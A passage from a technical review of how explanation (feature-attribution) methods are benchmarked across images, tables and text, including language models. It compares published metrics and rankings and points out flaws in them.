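| Tail | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| Beak | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| Feet | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Eyes | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The heat map ranks the beak above the tail, which is wrong for this network, and gets the rest right. The rank correlation is 0.9. FunnyBirds rescales it as FASS does, so that 0.5 means no correlation, which gives 0.95. The published averages are much lower:

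| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Even the best figure, 0.79, corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.58. Yet the same methods were often good at finding a set of parts that mattered, even when they misjudged the parts' relative importance. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, the prediction stayed the same for 86% to 94% of birds, depending on the network.

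LIME is missing from the table because the researchers treated its output as an on-off map with no degrees of importance. They entered zeros for LIME on two of the three qualities they averaged, so its overall score of about 0.3 doesn't show that it failed on those two.

The formula misses redundant parts, just as removing single pixels does. If either the wings or the tail is enough to identify a species, each has a g of 0. It overcounts when the network needs both parts. If the score falls from 10 to 3 whether one part is removed or both are, each part gets a g of 7, and the two add up to twice the actual fall.

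Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes a model handles each part separately, which real networks don't necessarily do. This assumption may also favour some designs. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, got the highest overall score. Another of their tests allows for redundancy by listing every set of parts that is enough to identify the species and comparing the explanation with the set that fits it best.

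Miró-Nicolau and his co-authors have since adapted the removal formula to tables and time series.

### Models with known workings

Setting a network's weights by hand removes any doubt about what it computes. *AttributionLab*'s main network identifies the most common colour among the patches in a picture. To detect a colour, it checks whether the red, green and blue values each match, adds the three results and subtracts 2, which gives 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matches, so every pixel of a patch matters equally.

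The background had a value of 20 in each colour channel. Integrated Gradients passed the test with that background as its reference but failed with the usual default, black, which is only slightly darker. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, borrow the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. Only the tests for tables use hand-set weights:

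| Data | What the tests contain | Model | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Weighted sums, conflicts, interactions, logical rules and other behaviours | Network with hand-set weights | A score for each column in most tests |
| Images | Shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds | Trained convolutional network or transformer | The area of the object |
| Text | Prompts with a trigger word | Fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters | The trigger word |

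The tests exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. In one table, some columns raise the score of every class equally, so they can't affect the predicted class. Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave these columns an average squared score of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalising step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. On ordinary data, a user might have blamed the method or the model.

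Even when every weight is known, someone still has to define the right scores. In the conflict test, one column cancels another. Suppose the first adds 3 to the output and the second cancels it, leaving 0. The answer key adds the first column before the second, so their scores are +3 and −3. Shapley values average over both orders, which gives +1.5 and −1.5. Shapley sampling had the lowest error on this test, 0.055, but even exact Shapley values would not match the key.

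For interactions, the key uses the opposite order. Suppose a model counts salary once for older clients and three times for younger ones, with zero as the reference for both columns. For a younger client with a salary of 2, the output is 6. The key adds age first, when there is no salary to multiply, so age gets 0 and salary gets 6. The Shapley values are 2 for age and 4 for salary. On this test, Integrated Gradients had no error and Shapley sampling had an error of 0.073. The difference between the two rankings therefore partly reflects the order that the benchmark's designers chose.

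In the balanced image test, the background does not help predict the label. Three gradient-based methods put 94% to 96% of their attribution on or just around the object for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer is less likely to combine neighbouring areas. Because the transformer's weights were learned rather than set by hand, we can't tell whether its explanations were worse or it really used more of the background.

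In the text test, the language model replies with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". Lee and colleagues trained two versions, one more aggressively than the other. For the aggressive version, removing one token at a time scored a perfect 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. For the milder version, no method scored above 0.08, even though both versions responded to the trigger in every test. Such an unusual word probably reaches the model as several tokens. If the milder version recognises it from a few of them, removing one token would change little, as with the bird whose wings or tail are enough.

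### From planted patches to ordinary evidence

A single planted token tests whether a method identifies the right token, but not whether it assigns the right amount of attribution. A method that ranks #0 first gets a perfect score whether #0 receives 90% of the attribution or 20%. In an ordinary review, dozens of words may each shift the prediction slightly, some up and some down. The L2 norm of the gradient, which did best on BERT's shortcuts, gives only positive scores, so it could rank "superb" and "slow" correctly by size without showing that they shift the prediction in opposite directions.

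Tests with planted cues suggest that success on simple cues doesn't carry over to subtler ones. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every one-token shortcut in full-length IMDB reviews, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the token mattered only in context. In photographs, SHAP's attribution to a watermark rose steadily as the network relied on it more, but the trend was weak or erratic for blur, hue and the other alterations. Sentiment spread over a paragraph or texture spread over an animal's coat is even less like a watermark.

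More realistic pictures don't necessarily solve this. Hesse and colleagues also tried photographic backgrounds and textured bird parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. They recommend using FunnyBirds alongside benchmarks of natural images.

XAI-Units contains an exception to Yang and Kim's reasonable argument that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. On the conflict test, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 for the hand-built network and only 0.060 for networks trained on the same task. The hand-built network has a single unit for each conflict, and cancellation shuts that unit off, leaving no gradient to follow. Lee and colleagues think that trained networks spread the conflict over many units, some of which stay active.

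Zhou and colleagues suggest that before explaining a real model, developers train a copy that has to use a known feature and check that their chosen explanation method finds it. For example, a hospital worried about timestamps on X-rays could plant timestamps in the copy's training images. This test is most informative when the planted feature resembles the suspected one, so it helps less with shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

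## Do results carry over from one type of data to another?

A developer who reads that SHAP did well on loan tables may want to use it on film reviews. Whether the result carries over depends on what "carry over" means. At the least, the score's formula has to work on the new data. The score should also measure the same thing there. To help anyone choose a method, the methods also have to rank in roughly the same order on both types of data.

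Even when methods keep the same ranking, the top method may perform poorly. Lee and colleagues ran five methods on their trigger-word language model. The methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but the top one scored 1.00 on one version and 0.08 on the other.

Researchers usually use different explanation methods and tests for different types of data. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices. For tables, researchers prefer TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for decision trees), KernelSHAP and LIME, and test them with ROAR or by insertion and deletion. For text, they prefer Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and methods designed for transformers, and use ERASER's scores. A published table result and a published text result therefore differ in method, test and model.

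### One set of metrics for images and text

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the same tests for images and text. It is a similar package to OpenXAI, and Himabindu Lakkaraju worked on both. It contains 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class, and a collection of film reviews. The researchers applied explanation methods to nine image networks and five language models related to BERT.

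Three of the five metrics are familiar from image tests: the average drop when the most relevant features are removed first (MoRF), the area between the two removal curves (ABPC), and infidelity. The fourth, a consensus score, applies one attribution method to several models, averages the resulting maps, and measures how closely each map matches the average. For the fifth, the researchers painted patches on photographs, reversed their labels, and trained networks on them. The score measures how well a heat map picks out the patch.

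These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Heat map | MoRF | ABPC | Consensus | Infidelity (lower is better) | Planted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | none | 3.015 | 0.078 |

Grad-CAM leads on three metrics, and each of the other two methods leads on one. The planted patch separates real methods from random scores but hardly separates the real methods from each other. MoRF hardly separates real methods from random scores, which get 0.599 while Grad-CAM gets only 0.628.

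The consensus score doesn't measure faithfulness to one model. An edge detector draws the same map whatever the network has learned, so it would score a perfect 1. A faithful method could also lose points. If eight networks recognise a horse by its body and a ninth relies on the source tag, the correct map for the ninth will differ from the average.

The five metrics don't all extend to text either. Li and colleagues break down the text results by metric only for MoRF, ABPC and consensus. They left RoBERTa out of the consensus comparison because it splits text into different tokens from the other language models, so its scores can't be matched to theirs token by token.

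### How far the metrics agree

MoRF and ABPC both use the same removal curve, but their correlation was only 0.29. The highest correlation was 0.58, between ABPC and consensus. Infidelity and consensus had a correlation of −0.59, which also indicates agreement because lower infidelity is better. MoRF had almost no correlation with either consensus or infidelity.

Li and colleagues suggest that ABPC, consensus and infidelity could substitute for one another. That seems to overstate how closely they agree, since a correlation of 0.58 means one score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

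These correlations also mix differences between methods with differences between models. Suppose two metrics score methods X and Y on two networks:

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, method X | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Network A, method Y | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Network B, method X | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network B, method Y | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On both networks, the two metrics rank the methods differently, but their correlation is 0.84 because both give network A higher scores. A single network with extreme scores can have a similar effect. Infidelity scores for VGG-16 had a standard deviation of 86.5 across methods, while those of the three real methods in the ResNet-50 table differ by less than 0.2.

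The correlations probably cover images only. The published p-value for the 0.58 correlation is 0.00024, which fits a sample of about 35 model-method pairs. M4 has 35 such pairs for images and 30 for text. So these figures don't show whether the metrics agree in the same way on film reviews.

### Rankings in M4

Li and colleagues ranked the methods tested on each model by standardising each metric across those methods, reversing the sign of infidelity, and adding the results. Grad-CAM came first on ResNet-50 with a score of 1.2, ahead of Integrated Gradients (−0.54) and SmoothGrad (−0.67).

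Standardising scores gives a tiny gap as much weight as a large one. Grad-CAM leads only because of a difference of at most 0.002 on the planted-patch test, where the three methods scored 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998. Without that test, SmoothGrad leads with about 0.5, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.0 and Integrated Gradients at −0.5, calculated from the published figures.

The ranking of methods changed between images and text. On all four vision transformers, the best method was a version of Bidirectional Explanations, which approximates a transformer's own computations. On text, it was best for only one of the five models, while Integrated Gradients and LIME were each best for two, though LIME's results benefit from its similarity to removal tests. SmoothGrad ranked third or fourth of five on the vision transformers and last on every language model. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise SmoothGrad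 adds to word embeddings is hard to tune. If so, a better setting might help.

The ranking of explanation methods also changed when only the size of the model changed. Grad-CAM ranked first on ResNet-50 and last on ResNet-101. Both versions of Bidirectional Explanations scored above average on BERT-base and below average on BERT-large. Since rankings change even within one model family, the differences between images and text can't all be due to the data. M4 leaves tabular data for future work, so it can't be compared directly with OpenXAI.

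### Ranking methods when metrics conflict

LATEC, a larger benchmark, covers images, volumes (three-dimensional scans) and point clouds (sets of points in space that represent an object), but not text or tables. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used it to test 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics. They used three datasets and three network designs for each data type, which made 7,560 combinations.

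Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure how simple an explanation is. Metrics for the same quality often disagreed. On images, in only about 27% of cases, the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings would for occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. They agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and for Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses many reference inputs instead of one.

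Averaging raw scores would let a metric with a wide range dominate, so Klein and colleagues used ranks:

1. Standardise a metric's scores and take each method's median for every combination of dataset and network.
2. Average a method's medians within one type of data, and rank the methods.
3. Repeat this for every metric.
4. Report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks.

Suppose one method ranks 5, 5, 6, 4 and 5 on five metrics, and another ranks 1, 9, 1, 9 and 5. Both have a mean rank of 5, but their standard deviations of 0.6 and 3.6 show that the second method's rank depends much more on the metric. The standard deviation is useful because the mean hides this difference. Ranks still don't show how large the gaps between methods are, and neither do M4's standardised scores.

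The rankings mostly held across datasets and network designs within one type of data, but changed much more between types. LIME had the worst average rank for faithfulness on images, about 14.7 out of 17, and the best on point clouds, 5.2 out of 14. On images, LIME scored superpixels or grid cells, and Klein and colleagues note that its performance depends strongly on how well these fit the picture. Part of the change may therefore come from how features were grouped.

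They recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because they found it consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. Their results for point clouds don't support this, because its mean faithfulness rank there was 8.0 out of 14 and seven methods did better.

The results for volumes need checking too. Three faithfulness metrics produced the same ranking of all 17 methods. That ranking largely follows the order in which the benchmark lists the methods, which suggests that the scores were tied and the software ordered the methods arbitrarily.

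The three simplicity metrics can be computed on both tables and images, but their scores mean different things. They give better scores to explanations that concentrate on few features. In a loan table, an explanation that names two columns is easier to understand than one that names ten. In a photograph, each pixel counts as a separate feature, so 300 scattered pixels count as simpler than a solid patch of 2,500. Grad-CAM's smooth maps ranked about 12th of 17 for simplicity, although they look less cluttered than most. Klein and colleagues advise caution with these results and call for new metrics or user studies.

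### One design for tables and images

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared tables with images directly. For both, they altered one part of the input and recorded how much the model's output changed. For images, they removed a beak or a wing from black-and-white silhouettes of the FunnyBirds. For tables, they used three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and lowered one column by a single step.

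Their similarity score treats the explanation and the true answer as shares that add up to 1, and sums the smaller share for each feature. If the true shares are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 and the explanation gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the similarity is 0.50 + 0.29 + 0.14 = 0.93. They also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises an explanation heavily for giving almost nothing to a feature that matters. Five methods appear in both experiments:

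| Method | Similarity, tables | Similarity, images | Divergence, tables (lower is better) | Divergence, images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.378 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 0.380 | 1.98 | 1.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 0.380 | 2.01 | 1.90 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 0.342 | 2.32 | 1.55 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 0.293 | 3.81 | 1.22 |

Whether the ranking carries over from tables to images in this experiment depends on the metric. The methods rank in nearly the same order on both when scored by similarity, but LIME moves from last on tables to first on images when scored by divergence.

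The table experiment favours the gradient by design, so the gradient's fall from 0.980 to 0.378 is less dramatic than it looks. Lowering a column by 0.01 and recording the change in output is almost the same as measuring the slope, whereas removing a whole wing measures something closer to a contribution.

The formula behind the table's labels shows how much this matters. It adds three terms and compares the total with 0.6:

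0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

Suppose a model's output follows this sum and the three values are 1, 0.2 and 0.2. The first column then contributes 0.50 of a total of 0.62, so an explanation that correctly reported the contributions would give that column 81% of the credit. The answer key gives it only 1%, because the sine curve is flat at its top and lowering the column by 0.01 barely changes the total. The correct explanation would therefore have a similarity of just 0.20 to the answer key.

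The similarity score also has a different chance level on each type of data. Two random three-way splits have an average similarity of 0.60, so KernelSHAP did no better than chance on the table and LIME did slightly worse. On a silhouette, random attributions fall mostly on the background. If the bird fills a fifth of the picture, random attributions can't score much above 0.2. An image score of 0.38 may therefore be further above chance than a table score of 0.60.

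KernelSHAP used 25 samples in both experiments. That is plenty for three columns, which have only eight subsets, but a picture divided into dozens of superpixels has far more subsets. The classifiers also differed, with a small network for the table and a ResNet-50 for the silhouettes. The comparison gives a reason to suspect that data type matters, but it can't show how much because it covers only three columns and no text.

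### Tables, text and images under one protocol

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, applied the same ten faithfulness metrics to six image tasks, four text tasks and two tables. A feature is a patch, a token or a column, and the formulas are otherwise the same. Six established methods appear in every task. On the two tables, these were their average ranks among nine methods:

| Method | Health survey | Wholesale customers |
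|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Occlusion | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| LIME | 4.7 | 2.7 |

DeepLIFT and LIME were the worst of the six methods on the health survey and the best on the wholesale data. The two rankings have a correlation of about −0.4, although both tasks used tables, the same kind of network and the same metrics. Since rankings can differ this much between two tables, a difference between one table and one collection of photographs is weak evidence that the type of data matters.

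Rankings also depended on the network. On one set of eye scans, KernelSHAP's average rank among 15 methods was 4.2 for a vision transformer and 12.1 for a ResNet.

The results for LIME and KernelSHAP may be mostly noise, because each used only ten samples per explanation. Also, more methods were ranked on images than on tabular data, so an average rank of 5 is a stronger result for images.

Guo and colleagues designed the study to promote their own method, also called DeepFaith, a network that learns to produce explanations. The method came first or joint first on all 12 tasks. But they used the ten metrics to select its training examples, and part of its training directly rewards what several of those metrics measure. Its success therefore shows that the metrics can guide training on all three types of data, but it isn't independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

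They also prove that one explanation can be the best on all ten metrics, but only if a single set of scores fits the effect of every possible removal as well as any scores could. Interactions can make this impossible. In the "not bad" example, deleting "not" alone lowers the output more than deleting both words. DeepFaith's scores can't be negative, so the total for both words can't be lower than the score for "not" alone.

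XAI-Units also covers all three types of data, but Integrated Gradients is the only method that Lee and colleagues ran on all of them. It did poorly only on text, possibly because the path from the reference to the input passes through embeddings that don't match any token. The metrics and models also differed between data types, so the results don't show how much of the poor performance is due to text.

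### Data type or model?

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 explanation methods to three networks: ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. It used only images, from ImageNet and ten medical collections, and scored the methods with six metrics.

SmoothGrad came first overall on ResNet-50 but second from last on the ViT. Grad-CAM came first on the ViT and fourth on ResNet-50. Occlusion came first on CLIP. Rankings also varied with the subject of the images. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank worsened from 2.67 on ImageNet photographs to 7.78 on CT scans, compared with a change from 2.17 to only 4.00 on the ViT.

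These results seem to conflict with LATEC, where rankings mostly held across network designs. This may be partly because the methods performed similarly. On ResNet-50, the top four methods had average ranks between 4.6 and 5.4 across the 11 datasets, and a method ranked at random would average 6. Small changes in the scores could easily reorder these four methods.

Some of the published ranks are also unreliable. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, not 2.67. The scores in the supplement do produce 4.50, which would put Guided Backpropagation first with 3.83. Grad-CAM still did worse on the three collections of CT scans, with ranks from 7.33 to 8.50.

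Two of the six metrics also have the same values as each other throughout the ImageNet and ResNet-50 results. One should measure the network's confidence as regions of a blurred image become sharp again, and the other should measure whether its prediction is correct. Averaging the ranks therefore counts one measurement twice. On two of the medical collections, ResNet-50 assigned almost every image to the same class, and all 11 methods scored 0.500 on both metrics. Some of the shift in results from natural to medical images may therefore come from poor classifiers.

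Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between the ViT and CLIP to training because, they say, both have the same design with 32-pixel patches. But their supplement lists a ViT with 16-pixel patches for ImageNet, so the design differs too.

Despite these faults, the main finding matches those of M4 and *DeepFaith*. Changing the network can change how the methods rank, even when the images stay the same. This makes comparisons across data types hard to interpret. OpenXAI tested explanations of logistic regressions and small networks, while most image benchmarks use convolutional networks and most text benchmarks use transformers. Differences that seem to come from the data type may partly come from the model.

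### An experiment that could separate the causes

In the closest existing comparison, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the outlines of their bird silhouettes into time series. KernelSHAP's similarity fell from 0.342 on the silhouettes to 0.007 on the time series, although both represented the same birds. But the classifier also changed, from a ResNet-50 to a much less accurate linear model, and the features changed from superpixels to as many as 1,251 separate points.

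A cleaner experiment would present the same information in three forms:

1. Generate records of eight facts, such as an applicant's debt and income, and label them with a known formula.
2. Show each record as a table row, as a text with one clause per fact, and as a picture with one coloured bar per fact.
3. Train the same design of transformer on each form, hiding random facts during training so that removal tests are fair. Repeat this with a second design and several random starting points.
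4. Measure how much each fact affects each trained network, and compare only networks that rely on the facts to a similar degree.
5. Run the same attribution methods with the same number of model runs, and score them with the same metrics, alongside random attribution and the best possible score.
6. Repeat everything with 32 and 128 facts.

The smallest records would have eight features to explain, whether these were columns, clauses or bars. Eight features have only 256 subsets, so exact Shapley values would take little computation. Training one network for each combination of three forms, three record sizes, two designs and five starting points would require 90 networks per labelling formula, which is practical if the networks are small.

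The change in explanation methods' rankings between data types should be compared with the change that occurs within one type. Suppose the rankings for two networks trained on the same table from different starting points have a correlation of 0.5. If the rankings for a table and a text also have a correlation of 0.5, there is no sign that the data type has an effect of its own. If the correlation between table and text is close to zero, the data type probably does have an effect. The same comparison would show the effects of the network design, the number of features and the metric.

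Such simple texts and pictures would lack much of what makes real ones difficult, so a second round could add those difficulties one at a time. Researchers could state each fact in two different sentences, spread it over thousands of pixels, or add a nearby word that reverses its meaning. If the ranking changed only when facts were repeated in the text, redundancy would be the cause, and duplicating columns in a table should change the ranking in the same way.

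## How are explanations tested when a language model writes text?

A classifier gives a film review a single label, so an explanation needs only one score for each token of the review. A language model might instead summarize the review as "The reviewer enjoyed the film, mainly for its ending." Each token of that summary is a separate output with its own attribution. "Enjoyed" may depend on "superb" in the review, and "ending" on the same word in the review. A 200-token review and a 50-token summary give 10,000 scores, not counting the influence of the summary's earlier tokens on its later ones. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) cite this difference as one reason methods designed for models like BERT are often unfaithful when applied to text generators.

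Removal tests also no longer have a fixed output to measure. Suppose we delete "superb" and run the model again. It might write "The critic liked the movie", which changes most of the words but keeps the verdict, or "The reviewer endured the film, mainly for its ending", which changes one word and reverses the verdict. We could measure how much the probability of the model's original sentence falls after the deletion. But part of that probability comes from the sentence's own earlier words, because "ending" is likely after "mainly for its" whatever the review contains. We could also let the model write a new text and compare the meanings, which usually requires a second model.

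A third difficulty is that a model may answer from memory rather than from the passage. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 test passages by joining part of a story to a few sentences of science, followed by a question about the science. A method scores well if it gives credit to the relevant science words and little to the story. In their example, the passage states that photosynthesis occurs mainly in the leaves, and the question asks where it takes place. Most language models can answer this without the passage. A faithful attribution for such a model might give the science sentence little credit, and the benchmark would count this as an error. Running each question without its passage would show which answers the model already knows.

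### Soft masking

Zhao and Shan adapted a test called soft masking to text generation in 2024. The test rescales each token's attribution score to lie between 0 and 1 and treats it as a probability. To measure the effect of keeping important tokens, it keeps each token's embedding with that probability and otherwise replaces it with zeros. To measure the effect of removing them, it deletes each embedding with that probability instead.

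The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token, over the whole vocabulary, before and after masking. This avoids choosing one word as the target. The measure is the Hellinger distance,

H(P, Q) = √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ) / √2

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. With a vocabulary of two words, a change from 90% and 10% to 40% and 60% gives a distance of 0.39.

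Write H₀ for the distance when every embedding is zero. The two scores, soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H(original, important tokens kept)) / H₀

Soft-NC = H(original, important tokens removed) / H₀

Higher is better for both. Soft-NC can exceed 1, because a partly masked text sometimes changes the output more than an empty one does.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) show that these scores favour methods that give high scores to everything. Suppose the input is "The film was superb", and the model's output depends only on "superb". If "superb" stays, nothing changes, and if it goes, the output is the same as for an empty text. Two methods give these scores:

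| | The | film | was | superb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Method B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Method A has found the right word and Method B doesn't distinguish between the words, but B gets the higher expected Soft-NS, 0.70 against 0.64, because that score is the chance that "superb" stays. Soft-NC gives the same two numbers because B also deletes more.

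The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target share π. For π = 0.35, α is 0.5 for A, so taking the square root of each score gives 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.80. B's scores all become 0.35. Both methods then keep 1.4 tokens on average, and the expected Soft-NS is 0.80 for A and 0.35 for B. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random draws at each, and report the area under the curve.

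### How the correction changed the ranking

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing measures the effect of blanking out one token's representation at a time.

| Method | Tokens kept, original test | Soft-NS, original | Soft-NS, corrected | Soft-NC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 | 0.433 |
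| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.420 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 | 0.437 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.410 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 | 0.404 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.402 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 | 0.399 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.412 |

The original test ranked random attribution second because that method kept 80 tokens, while value zeroing kept 8. After the correction, random attribution came last on Soft-NS and value zeroing moved from last to second. Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected scores in their comparison, so their faithfulness rankings may partly reflect how high each method's scores tend to be.

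In the corrected removal test on these reviews, random attribution still beat Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and both simple gradient methods. Huang and Chan also note that attribution methods mostly beat random scores only when more than half of the input remains. They can't tell whether the model needs that much context or whether the methods rank the top tokens badly.

Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC over five datasets, 0.919 compared with 0.887 for DeepLIFT. That lead comes from BoolQ, where scores reached 2.4, while most other scores were below 0.8. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls to fourth, behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines, separately for each dataset and model. This gives it an advantage over methods run with default settings.

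### Which models can researchers test this way?

Soft masking requires access to a model's embeddings, and gradient methods to its weights, so these tests cover open-weight models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Huang and Chan also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama, compressed to fit on one graphics processor. On that model, plain attention had the best average Soft-NS, and random attribution beat three of the seven methods on Soft-NC.

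Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured how much of the correct next token's probability remained after they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros (disruption), and again when they kept only those tokens (recovery). A good explanation has low disruption and high recovery. On the longer inputs, they masked only the passage or review and left the instructions intact. This is sensible because a model without its instructions may fail for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

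One method traces the answer token backwards through the network in a single pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, its recovery minus disruption was 74.8 for questions about a passage, slightly higher than the 72.4 for average attention weights. On film reviews it scored 30.2, while the next best method scored 11.9 and random attribution 1.5. Praise spread over a whole review is harder to locate than one answer in a paragraph. On the passage questions, the method had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 129 seconds compared with about 5,400 for two methods that need many forward passes.

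All of this explains one token, the correct answer. It leaves open how to explain a paragraph.

### Models seen only through their outputs

Many commercial models provide neither gradients nor embeddings, but an evaluator can still edit the prompt and read the new reply. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) did this with whole sentences in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They turned the fact tables of Wikipedia biographies into lists of short sentences, asked a model to write a biography from those facts alone, and picked one sentence of the biography to explain.

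An explanation selects some of the prompt sentences. The model then writes one new biography from only the selected sentences and another from only the rest. The scores measure how far the chosen sentence survives in each:

sufficiency = survival with only the selected sentences

comprehensiveness = survival without the selected sentences

gap = sufficiency − comprehensiveness

Here sufficiency should be high and comprehensiveness low, the reverse of ERASER. Suppose survival is 1 with the full prompt, 0.9 with the selected sentences and 0.2 without them. On this scale sufficiency is 0.9 and comprehensiveness 0.2. ERASER records the falls instead, so the same result would be a sufficiency of 0.1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8. Anyone comparing papers has to check which version they use:

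| Test | Important parts removed | Only important parts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER | Higher is better | Lower is better |
| Soft masking | Higher is better | Higher is better |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Lower is better | Higher is better |
| Rezaee and colleagues | Lower is better | Higher is better |

Rezaee and colleagues measured survival in three ways. A language-inference model judged whether the new text implies the chosen sentence, an embedding model measured the similarity of the closest new sentence, and the third score used the probability of the original wording, which requires access to token probabilities. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B:

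| Who or what selects the sentences | Implication | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI, the proposed method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Matching words between fact and output | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

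Simple word matching does worse than ESCI on implication but far better than every other method on probability, which is unsurprising when a biography repeats the wording of its facts. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of survival measure. Rezaee and colleagues prefer implication because it allows for different wordings. They write that ESCI beat the models' own explanations. This is true for Llama, but for Gemma-2-9B the model's own explanation had the largest implication gap, 0.289 compared with 0.228 for ESCI.

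The implication score also has a weakness, because the judge normally chooses between "implied", "contradicted" and "neutral", but the test discards "neutral". If a new biography never mentions the fact, the judge might give 2% to "implied", 2% to "contradicted" and 96% to "neutral". Discarding "neutral" then produces a survival score of 0.5. Comprehensiveness stayed above 0.4 for every method. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to models writing plausible text from memory, but discarding "neutral" could be another cause.

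The test also does not limit how many sentences an explanation can select, so, as with ERASER's rationales, one that selects the entire prompt could score well even though it would explain nothing.

The adapted LIME needs 1,000 model calls to explain one prompt of about 15 sentences. ESCI uses 20,000 calls to learn which prompts and replies go together and none after that, so it needs fewer calls in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. But ESCI has to be trained separately for each target model, and because it learns which sentences go together, it may pick a sentence that fits the reply even if the model didn't use it. Where token probabilities are available, leaving out one sentence at a time takes only about 15 extra runs per prompt, and its implication gap of 0.123 on Llama was slightly better than ESCI's.

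### Asking the model to explain itself

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. The model gives it along with the answer, and no special access is needed. The explanation usually sounds reasonable, but that is little evidence that it is faithful.

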